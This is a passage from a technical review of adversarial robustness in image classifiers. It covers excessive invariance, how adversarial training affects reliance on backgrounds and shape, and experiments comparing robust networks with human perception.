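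Some networks resist unfamiliar attacks better than their ordinary robust accuracy would suggest. One by Pang and colleagues ranked only 70th for ordinary robust accuracy, at 53.8%, but scored 46.2% under unfamiliar attacks, compared with 35.8% for the top-ranked network. Attacks designed for the Pang network might lower its score.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ImageNet ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Accuracy under PGD attack had no significant correlation with accuracy on most of the other benchmarks, which included corrupted images and sketches. This result is compatible with the strong correlations above because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared robust networks with each other and also attacked the shifted images, while Gavrikov and Keuper included many networks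 without adversarial training and measured accuracy on the altered images without an attack.

### When the label changes but the answer does not

A network can also be too stable, keeping its answer when a change to the image has made a different label correct. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) studied this excessive invariance by looking for images that have different correct labels but produce the same activity in an inner layer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a network's final answer and to changes of limited size.

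Robustness training produces this error whenever the budget is large enough to change the correct label. Suppose the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 is 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.4 trains the network to answer "3" for every image within 0.4 of the original, including the 5. A budget of 0.3 avoids this but doesn't protect the network against changes of 0.5 that leave the digit a clear 3.

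No single budget solves both problems, because these distances do not match how people judge images. In an ImageNet example, an ℓ2 change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. Under such a distance, any image would be closer to examples of its own class than to examples of any other, so the nearest labelled example would always have the correct label.

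They tested for the problem on MNIST, where networks can withstand large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program found the training image of another class that was closest after small rotations and shifts, then used it to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At a budget of 0.4, 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones got a new label that at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on.

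One network tested on these images was certified, meaning a proof guaranteed that it would give the original label to at least 87% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but some of the images it covered no longer showed the original digit.

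More robust networks did worse on this test. Among the images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. These two figures come from a few dozen images at most, but agreement with people also fell as the training budget rose from 0 to 0.4. The excessive stability extended to changes larger than the training budget, although the robustness did not. A network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4, but one trained at 0.2 was more likely than an ordinary network to miss real changes of 0.3 or more.

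Such networks still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains features that are more robust than they should be. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict the digit 8, and a change of 0.4 does not remove that link. This feature is spurious because bright pixels do not make a digit an 8. Training against large pixel changes favours it because an attacker can hardly alter it. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

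On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and some defences have aimed to withstand changes of 32/255. The usual size, 8/255, is far smaller, though it already makes some images invalid.

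## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on backgrounds?

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training often makes a network rely more on spurious features such as backgrounds. Several papers have traced adversarial examples to spurious correlations. If they are right, we would expect the opposite result, because adversarial training makes a network drop patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

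There had been earlier signs of this. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not reduce the accuracy that networks lose on random backgrounds. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, then measured how much networks use the object and the background. They outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures from ten broad classes, added random noise to either the object or the background, and compared the resulting accuracies:

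relative foreground sensitivity = (a_b − a_o) ÷ (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_b is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_o the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā their mean. The divisor is the largest gap possible at that mean, which allows comparison between networks that differ in their general resistance to noise. If a network is 80% accurate with noisy backgrounds and 60% accurate with noisy objects, its sensitivity is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33. A network that is equally accurate under both kinds of noise has a sensitivity of zero.

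Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all the groups tested, far below ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey. Heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each answer overlapped with the object to a similar degree in all the networks, so they did not reveal the difference.

### How a limited attack makes a spurious feature useful

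To explain this result, Moayeri and colleagues analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of features, θ·x. In their setting, y depends only on the core features and noise, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones.

Let r = y − θ·x be the model's error on an unaltered example. A perturbation δ changes this error to r − θ·δ. If the attacker's limit is ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, Hölder's inequality says that θ·δ can be at most ε‖θ‖q in size. The attacker can always reach that maximum, with whichever sign makes the error larger. Adversarial training therefore minimises

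E[(|r| + ε‖θ‖q)²]

where q is the dual norm of p, given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. In effect, the attack adds a penalty on the weights, and its form depends on the norm:

| Limit on the attack | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|
| ℓ1, the sum of all changes | The largest single weight |
| ℓ2, the overall length of the change | The overall length of the list of weights |
| ℓ∞, the largest single change | The sum of the absolute weights |

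If the data are normally distributed, the average works out as

σ² + 1.6 · σ · ε‖θ‖q + ε²‖θ‖q²

where σ² is the mean squared error on clean data and 1.6 is a rounded value of 2√(2/π). Ordinary training minimises only σ², so with enough data it gives the spurious features no weight.

Using a spurious feature can make a model more robust to ℓ2 attacks. An attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation budget on the core features if the model uses only those, but has to divide it if the model also uses a spurious feature. The spurious feature predicts the label less reliably, so the model loses some accuracy on clean data, but each attack does less damage.

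An invented example with one core and one spurious feature shows the size of the effect. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The label is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε is 0.5. One model has weights of 1 and 0, and the other has weights of 0.7 and 0.25:

| | Core feature only (1, 0) | Both features (0.7, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on clean data | 0.010 | 0.0275 |
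| Robust loss, ℓ2 attack | 0.340 | 0.264 |
| Robust loss, ℓ∞ attack | 0.340 | 0.379 |
| Squared error on clean data if the correlation vanishes | 0.010 | 0.1625 |

Against the first model, an ℓ2 attacker moves the core feature by 0.5, which changes the prediction by 0.5. Against the second, the best attack moves the core feature by 0.47 and the spurious one by 0.17, which changes the prediction by only 0.37. This smaller change more than makes up for the second model's larger clean error. Some of the gain comes from smaller weights, but the best model that uses only the core feature, with a weight of about 0.93, still has a robust loss of 0.322.

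The last row shows that if the two features are unrelated in new data, the second model's squared error on clean data is 16 times that of the first. Moayeri and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated a shift by randomly changing how the spurious features relate to the core ones. The shift consistently harmed models that used all the features more than it harmed models restricted to the core features.

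### Why the ℓ∞ norm is different

An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by the full 0.5 at once. Against the second model, moving both features by 0.5 changes the prediction by 0.475, only slightly less than the change of 0.5 in the first model. This small gain in robustness does not justify the accuracy lost by using the spurious feature.

This changes if the spurious feature varies over a wider range than the core one. If its values in the example are three times as large, a weight of 0.083 contributes as much to the prediction as 0.25 did before. The sum of the weights falls from 0.95 to 0.783 and the ℓ∞ robust loss from 0.379 to 0.285, so using both features is better than using the core feature alone. A background fits this description if an attacker would need much larger pixel changes to disguise it than to disguise the object.

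In simulations with two core and three spurious features of similar scale, Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on the spurious features grew with the attack budget for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but not for ℓ∞ attacks. When they scaled up the spurious features, reliance grew for ℓ∞ attacks too. Under strong ℓ1 attacks, the model weighted all the features about equally because the penalty depends only on the largest weight. With equal weights, six spurious features out of ten account for 60% of the total squared weight.

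The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This assumption fits an object and its background but not, for example, a colour cast over the whole picture. The theory also describes the loss averaged over unlimited data, whereas real adversarial training has too few examples.

### Twenty adversarially trained ResNets

Moayeri and colleagues studied ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each architecture had been trained with five ℓ2 budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The ResNet-50 without adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 56.1% at the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5% at the largest ℓ∞ budget.

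On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget lost more accuracy than the ordinary network of the same design when same-class backgrounds were replaced with random ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The absolute drop may understate the effect, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

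For Waterbirds, each network's features were kept fixed and only a new final layer was trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The gap between the majority and minority groups was larger than in the ordinary network for all ten networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations and for six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. On both datasets, the gaps tended to grow with the perturbation budget. The adversarial training used ImageNet, so the Waterbirds result concerns the features learned there. Adversarial training on Waterbirds itself might have a different effect.

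In noise tests on the ten-class images of Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks reduced networks' sensitivity to the object relative to the background. Larger ℓ2 budgets reduced it further, although the earlier study had found that the budget made little difference. A second test used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and added noise to core or spurious regions. There, relative sensitivity to the core regions fell with ℓ2 training but not with ℓ∞ training.

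Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale condition explains this null result. With only ten classes, the backgrounds differ greatly, so an attacker needs a large change to turn one into another. With 1,000 classes, many backgrounds are similar, so a small change may be enough. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the scale of the spurious features in either dataset.

They repeated the tests on a wider ResNet-50 and on five other convolutional designs trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and got similar results. For the wider network, the gap on ImageNet-9 was 50% larger after training with an ℓ2 budget of 5 than after ordinary training. In some cases, though, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which their theory does not explain.

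### ObjectNet and newer architectures

Moayeri and colleagues also compared accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects with accuracy on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the object and the background alike. They divided both by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, because adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on those. The ImageNet-C ratio was roughly the same for all the networks, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower after adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial training hurts only when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

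That conclusion goes too far. Their ImageNet-C results cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but not weather, and Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training greatly lowers accuracy on foggy images. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation along with the background, so the background may not be the cause of a lower score.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet models, including newer designs. The adversarially trained ones in this table had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and Swin, XCiT and ViT are transformers:

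| Network | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial | ObjectNet, ordinary | ObjectNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 17.9% | 9.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| XCiT-L | 83.0% | 75.1% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

Adversarial training cost four of the six networks more percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, even though their ObjectNet scores started much lower. ResNet-50 lost slightly fewer points on ObjectNet (8.8 compared with 9.8), but this was about half of its accuracy there. ViT-B lost only half a point on ObjectNet. Liu and colleagues suspect that attacked images add useful variety to the training data for ViT, whose design builds in fewer assumptions about images. The ordinary ViT-B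 was also a weak baseline, since a ViT-B first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 27.4% on ObjectNet.

However, the same study's results for older networks suggest that dividing by clean accuracy does not fully correct for differences in clean accuracy. VGG-19, an ordinary network from 2014, has a clean accuracy of 72.2% and scores 13.4% on ObjectNet. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 has almost the same scores, 72.4% and 13.0%, so one might expect its low ratio from any network of that accuracy. Some more accurate networks do still differ. With clean accuracies of about 78%, the ordinary ResNet-152 scores 20.0% on ObjectNet and the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scores 17.7%. ObjectNet is weaker evidence about backgrounds than ImageNet-9, where only the background changes.

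Adversarial training also lowered the ImageNet-C scores of most networks that Liu and colleagues tested, but it improved accuracy on some collections of drawings and other artwork. ResNet-50's accuracy on one of these collections, ImageNet-R, rose from 35.4% to 40.3%. Liu and colleagues take these gains as a sign that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, but a network can evidently do so and still depend on the background.

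### Edited backgrounds and pictures without the object

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves visible edges, which might affect the two kinds of network differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, instead used a diffusion model to redraw the backgrounds of 4,352 animal pictures and blend the animals into them. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| New background | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
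|---|---|---|
| Simpler texture | 7.30 | 4.75 |
| More complex texture | 13.35 | 13.62 |
| Taken from a random picture | 13.34 | 15.25 |
| Designed to mislead a classifier | 29.92 | 37.87 |

The adversarially trained network started from a lower accuracy, 81.96% compared with 92.69%, so its relative losses on the last two kinds of background are even larger. It lost 19% of its original accuracy on random backgrounds, while the ordinary network lost 14%. On misleading backgrounds, it lost 46% and the ordinary network lost 32%. The diffusion model generated these backgrounds to fool a separate classifier, so neither network in the table was attacked directly.

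Simpler backgrounds hurt the adversarially trained network less than the ordinary one. Part of this difference comes from the editing process, since redrawing a picture without trying to change its complexity made the ordinary network lose 1.97 points and the adversarially trained one only 0.66. Even allowing for this, the adversarially trained network lost less. It seems to tolerate the removal of background texture fairly well and to have more trouble when the background suggests another class. In further tests, the losses grew with the ℓ2 budget used in training.

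A more direct test is to show a network the spurious feature without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected 75 real photographs of this kind for each of 100 ImageNet classes, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. The study scored each network by the chance that it gives a higher probability for the class to a randomly chosen image of the class than to a randomly chosen picture of the spurious feature alone. A network that ignored the spurious feature should score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the network cannot tell the two kinds of image apart.

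Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers found the spurious features by examining the first robust network and used it to help choose the photographs. They did not use the second robust network for either step, and it scored almost as low. The robust networks were also less accurate, classifying less than 58% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Scores varied a good deal among ordinary networks, but even the lowest, from a ResNet-101, was 0.748.

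### A colour cue that raises robust accuracy

If a spurious feature is hard to disguise, adding it to the data should make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting the images in CIFAR-10. At the strongest setting, 95% of the images in the first five classes were tinted red and 5% green, and the proportions were reversed in the other five classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these images with standard training and attacked them on test images tinted the same way.

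Accuracy rose with the strength of the link between tint and class, both on clean images and under attack. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This makes sense because the tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about 64 brightness steps, while the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget allows changes of only 8. A network that recognised only the tint could narrow its guess from ten classes to five and be right 19% of the time. Making pictures brighter or darker according to their class had a similar effect.

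Backgrounds can have the same effect as the tint. The researchers retrained adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 pictures with either same-class or random backgrounds, then tested each network on the same kind of picture. Accuracy was higher with same-class backgrounds, and in nearly all cases the advantage was larger under attack than on clean images.

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by attacking images from the same collection as the training images, where backgrounds still predict labels. A network can therefore raise its robust accuracy by relying more on the background, and the standard test cannot distinguish this from better recognition of the object.

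### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on spurious features

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the cases in which ℓ∞ training seemed to help. In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, ordinary training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training could only leave their influence at zero or increase it. Wang and colleagues study classification with a noisy core feature, where a spurious feature adds useful information. Even an ordinary classifier therefore uses the spurious feature, as real networks use backgrounds.

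In their model, the outcome depends on two properties of the data. The strength of the correlation is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, and separability is how far apart the two classes are on a feature relative to its spread.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why both matter. Each feature averages +μ or −μ and has a standard deviation of 1. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 70% of the examples, its average in the direction of the correct class is 0.7μ − 0.3μ = 0.4μ. An ℓ∞ attack moves every feature by the same amount towards the wrong class, so it removes a larger share of whichever average is smaller. A standard linear classifier trained on the attacked data then lowers that feature's weight by the same share. For an attack of size 0.1:

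| Case | Core average | Spurious average | Share of core average removed | Share of spurious average removed | Relative reliance on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% agreement, μ = 1 for both | 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 25% | Falls |
| 95% agreement, μ = 1 for core and 2 for spurious | 1 | 1.8 | 10% | 6% | Rises |
| 95% agreement, μ = 2 for core and 1 for spurious | 2 | 0.9 | 5% | 11% | Falls |

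An ℓ2 attack concentrates on the features with the largest weights. In the first case, the core feature has the largest weight, so an ℓ2 attack of length 0.1 removes about 10% of the core feature's average but only 5% of the spurious feature's. Reliance on the spurious feature therefore rises, whereas it fell under the ℓ∞ attack.

The full analysis shows the same pattern. With a moderate correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced test data, where the spurious feature no longer helps, over a wide range of feature separabilities. With a very strong correlation, they improved it only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the spurious feature was easier to separate and the correlation was strong, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations reduced accuracy.

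Wang and colleagues replaced adversarial training with a two-stage procedure to make the mathematics manageable. They fit a classifier to clean data, used it to attack the training examples once, and then fit a second classifier to the attacked examples. They also ran a version that recomputed the attack at every step, as adversarial training does, and its results matched the theory. But all the experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, and the theoretical results they plotted are for a very small perturbation budget of 0.01.

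They have not tested the prediction on photographs, where separability is hard to measure, but the strength of the correlation is easy to control. One could build versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 60% to 95% of the training pictures, and adversarially train networks on each version under both norms. If the theory carries over to deep networks, ℓ∞ training should reduce the use of backgrounds at the lower end of that range. It should increase their use at the upper end, provided that water and forest are easier to tell apart than the birds.

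## Do adversarially trained classifiers recognise objects as people do?

Adversarial training can make a network depend more on backgrounds, but it also makes networks rely more on shape than on texture, as people do. Several experiments have tested the extent of this similarity.

### From texture towards shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on photographs repainted by style transfer, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the outlines. They counted only pictures whose originals the network had classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 7.3% of the repainted pictures correctly, while versions trained against ℓ∞ attacks got 18% to 21%. An ordinary network deliberately undertrained to have similarly low accuracy on unaltered images got 7.2%, so low accuracy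 alone does not explain the gain. On Caltech-256, the gain was much smaller, from 16.8% to between 20% and 22%.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran the cue-conflict test of shape against texture on three ordinary ImageNet networks and on versions trained against ℓ2 changes of length 3. The first row of the table gives the shape score, and the others give accuracy on altered photographs that both versions had classified correctly before the alteration:

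| Test (ordinary → adversarially trained) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape score | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
| Repainted by style transfer | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |
| Shuffled tiles | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
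| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 35.1% → 44.9% | 58.3% → 38.8% | 56.9% → 48.8% |

The networks did better in all but one of the tests that remove texture, and much worse when shuffling destroyed the shape. This agreement matters because a network can have a high shape score but low accuracy. Here, each network matched one of the cues on at least 669 of the 1,200 images. However, the best result on silhouettes was only 24.1%.

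Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have fewer units that detect whole objects, even though these networks prefer shape. They compared the area of an image where each unit is active with areas that people had marked for about 1,400 concepts, and labelled the unit with the concept that fitted best. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. Across the three networks, 10% to 15% of the units switched from detecting objects and parts to detecting these simpler patterns.

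Chen and colleagues then switched off AlexNet's units one at a time and counted how many shape answers and texture answers changed. In the ordinary network, the texture detectors mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers, but in the adversarially trained network they mattered about equally for both. The researchers conclude that most units in an adversarially trained network are general detectors of simple patterns, which can help it recognise a shape or a texture.

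Some of these simple patterns belong to backgrounds. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer units that detected dogs and 40 more that detected sky. These counts fit the evidence that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds, but they do not show how the network uses those units.

### Shape preference and generalisation

If people recognise altered pictures well because they use shape, networks with higher shape scores should also cope better with such pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this on their 48 ResNet-50 networks. The table shows those trained against ℓ∞ attacks. ImageNet-R consists of drawings and other artwork, ImageNet-C of corrupted photographs, and the attack in the last column has a budget of only 0.5/255:

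| Training budget | Shape score | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 75.8% | 35.8% | 40.9% | 18.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.7% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 41.0% | 38.8% | 66.4% |
| 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 37.5% | 65.3% |
| 4/255 | 62% | 63.9% | 38.9% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 34.8% | 28.8% | 52.6% |

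The shape score rises steadily with the budget but stays well below the 96% that people reach. Accuracy on artwork and under attack rises and then falls, peaking at a shape score of about 45%.

Much of the fall probably comes from the general loss of accuracy. The network trained at 8/255 gets only 54.5% of the images right without an attack, and the weak attack lowers this slightly, to 52.6%. Its score on artwork is 64% of its score on ImageNet, compared with 47% for the network trained without attacks. Relying more on shape may therefore help with artwork, but not enough to make up for the general loss of accuracy.

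Networks with similar shape scores can also generalise very differently. One trained on heavily altered images, without any attacks, had a shape score of 52%, close to the 54% of the network trained at 2/255. It got 46.8% right on ImageNet-R and 59.5% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.3% and 37.5% for the 2/255 network.

Across all 48 networks, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell as the shape score rose. The most accurate network, at 80.3%, had a shape score of only 17%. Gavrikov and Keuper do not claim that shape preference causes the lower accuracy, and their adversarially trained networks are a narrow sample because they differ only in attack settings.

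Blurring the test images can raise a network's shape score without any change to the network. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested this on a large CLIP model with a shape score of 60%. The score rose as they increased the blur, because blur removes fine texture and leaves the broad outlines. Adversarial training also makes networks rely less on fine detail, which may explain part of its effect on the shape score.

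Ignoring fine detail may still be a real similarity to human vision. Wolff and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is how often a network and a person are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a network and a person each get 80% of the images right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 77% instead, the error consistency is (77 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.28. The CLIP model averaged 0.28 without blur and 0.37 with moderate blur. The people in these tests saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision filters out much fine detail in such short glimpses.

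*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) tested networks on images reduced to their fine detail. Ordinary XCiT transformers beat people on these images by about 23%, while adversarially trained ones did slightly worse than people. Adversarial training therefore brought the networks' performance closer to that of people by making them worse at the task. It also made networks more sensitive to changes in contrast, to rotation and to one kind of noise, so it did not make them more like people in every way.

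### Perturbations that change what people see

A more direct test of similarity is to compute a perturbation on a network and see whether it changes people's answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran this test with ResNet-50 networks and nine broad ImageNet categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories.

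The largest perturbations in the main tests had an ℓ2 length of 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. This is ten times the budget used to train the network whose perturbations affected people most, and far beyond the usual attack budgets. However, random noise of this length does not affect people's answers, and two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart.

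Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations computed on an ordinary network hardly changed what people reported, while those computed on an adversarially trained network made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When these perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending the picture with a photograph of the target category, under the same size limit, had no such effect, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

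The network had evidently learned patterns that people also use to tell these categories apart. The match was incomplete, though, because perturbations had to be about twice as large for people to make errors as often as a second adversarially trained network. Training with a larger perturbation budget did not improve the match, since perturbations from a network trained with a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those from the network trained with a budget of 3.

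### Images that match inside a network

Gaziv and colleagues looked for image changes that alter a network's classification and tested whether they also alter people's. A network's response can also stay the same when an image changes in a way that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using "model metamers", different images that produce nearly the same activity inside a network.

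To make each test image, the researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at a chosen layer, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity there. Later layers depend only on this activity, so they also respond in nearly the same way, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network discards only information that people don't use to name an object, people should recognise the object in the new image too.

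About 20 people in each experiment sorted such images into 16 categories. Images matched at an early layer of an ordinary network were easy to recognise, but those matched at the last layers usually looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Images from adversarially trained networks were significantly more recognisable. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not make the images more recognisable, so the benefit came from the attacks rather than from variety in the training images. But people still recognised the late-layer images from adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs.

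Neither shape preference nor robustness itself seems to explain the improvement. Training networks on repainted photographs raises their shape score, but the images these networks produced were as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not produce significantly more recognisable images (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Something else about adversarial training seems to help, but Feather and colleagues do not identify it.

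Other networks usually could not recognise the images that people could not recognise, and they did best on the images that people recognised best. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, because images from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise too.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

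In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. If two networks give an image different labels, at most one of them can agree with a person, so they searched for images that make two networks disagree as strongly as possible.

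They did not adjust pixels directly, because earlier work had shown that this often produces images in which people see no object at all. Instead, they adjusted the input to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that every result contained something that looked like an object. For networks 1 and 2 and two different classes A and B, the search minimised

−log *p*₁(A) − log *p*₂(B)

where *p*₁(A) is the probability that network 1 gives to class A and *p*₂(B) the probability that network 2 gives to class B. If network 1 gives "lion" 90% and network 2 gives "race car" 80%, the total is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If network 2 gives "race car" only 5%, it is about 3.1. The search program proposed 22 inputs at a time, scored the resulting images and moved towards the better ones for up to 500 rounds. It did not use the networks' gradients, so obfuscated gradients could not mislead it.

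The eight classes were bird, frog, dog, lion, ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane. There are 56 ordered pairs of classes and six pairs of the four networks. For each combination of class pair and network pair, Reznik and colleagues kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so that every image had ten judgments. They chose between the two networks' labels, without a time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

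Each network was scored on the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The last column shows how well the majority of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's choice:

| | Agreement with individual people | Other people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 85.0% to 86.8% |
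| ViT-B | 48.6% | 85.0% to 86.8% |

Ambiguous images do not explain the low scores. When all ten people classified an image the same way, the networks still agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a person said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched theirs more than 92% of the time.

### What the selection does to the scores

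Part of this result follows from how the images were chosen. Suppose one network labels an image "lion" and the other "race car", and eight of ten people choose "lion". The first network agrees with 80% of the answers and the second with 20%. The two scores add up to 100% however people answer, so the average over all four networks must be 50%.

An individual network could still have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four networks, but who disagreed with each other about as much as real people do. That network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images designed to target it. In the real experiment, none of the four scored close to that, so none was much more like people than the others.

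The experiment shows that, for every pair of networks and pair of classes tested, there are images that the two networks classify differently, and that people mostly agree about what these images show. The scores near 50% do not measure how often robust networks disagree with people in general, because the search keeps only images on which two networks disagree. Four networks that matched people on 99% of ordinary pictures, but made different mistakes on the rest, could also score about 50% in this experiment.

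Networks that had no part in making or choosing the images give a fairer comparison, because nothing forces their average to 50%. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more adversarially trained networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images, excluding close relatives of the original four. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, which is a better benchmark for a single network than the majority's 85.9%, because a majority vote evens out individual quirks. Chance agreement is 50%, so the networks were on average a little over halfway from chance to the agreement between two people.

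The remaining gap of 14 points was still measured on unusual images. The search chose them to expose errors in four robust networks, and the 17 others may share some of those errors because they were trained on the same photographs and often had similar designs. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs. The study also included no networks without adversarial training, so it cannot show whether such training helped. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Golan and colleagues (2020), which used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to side with the robust network.

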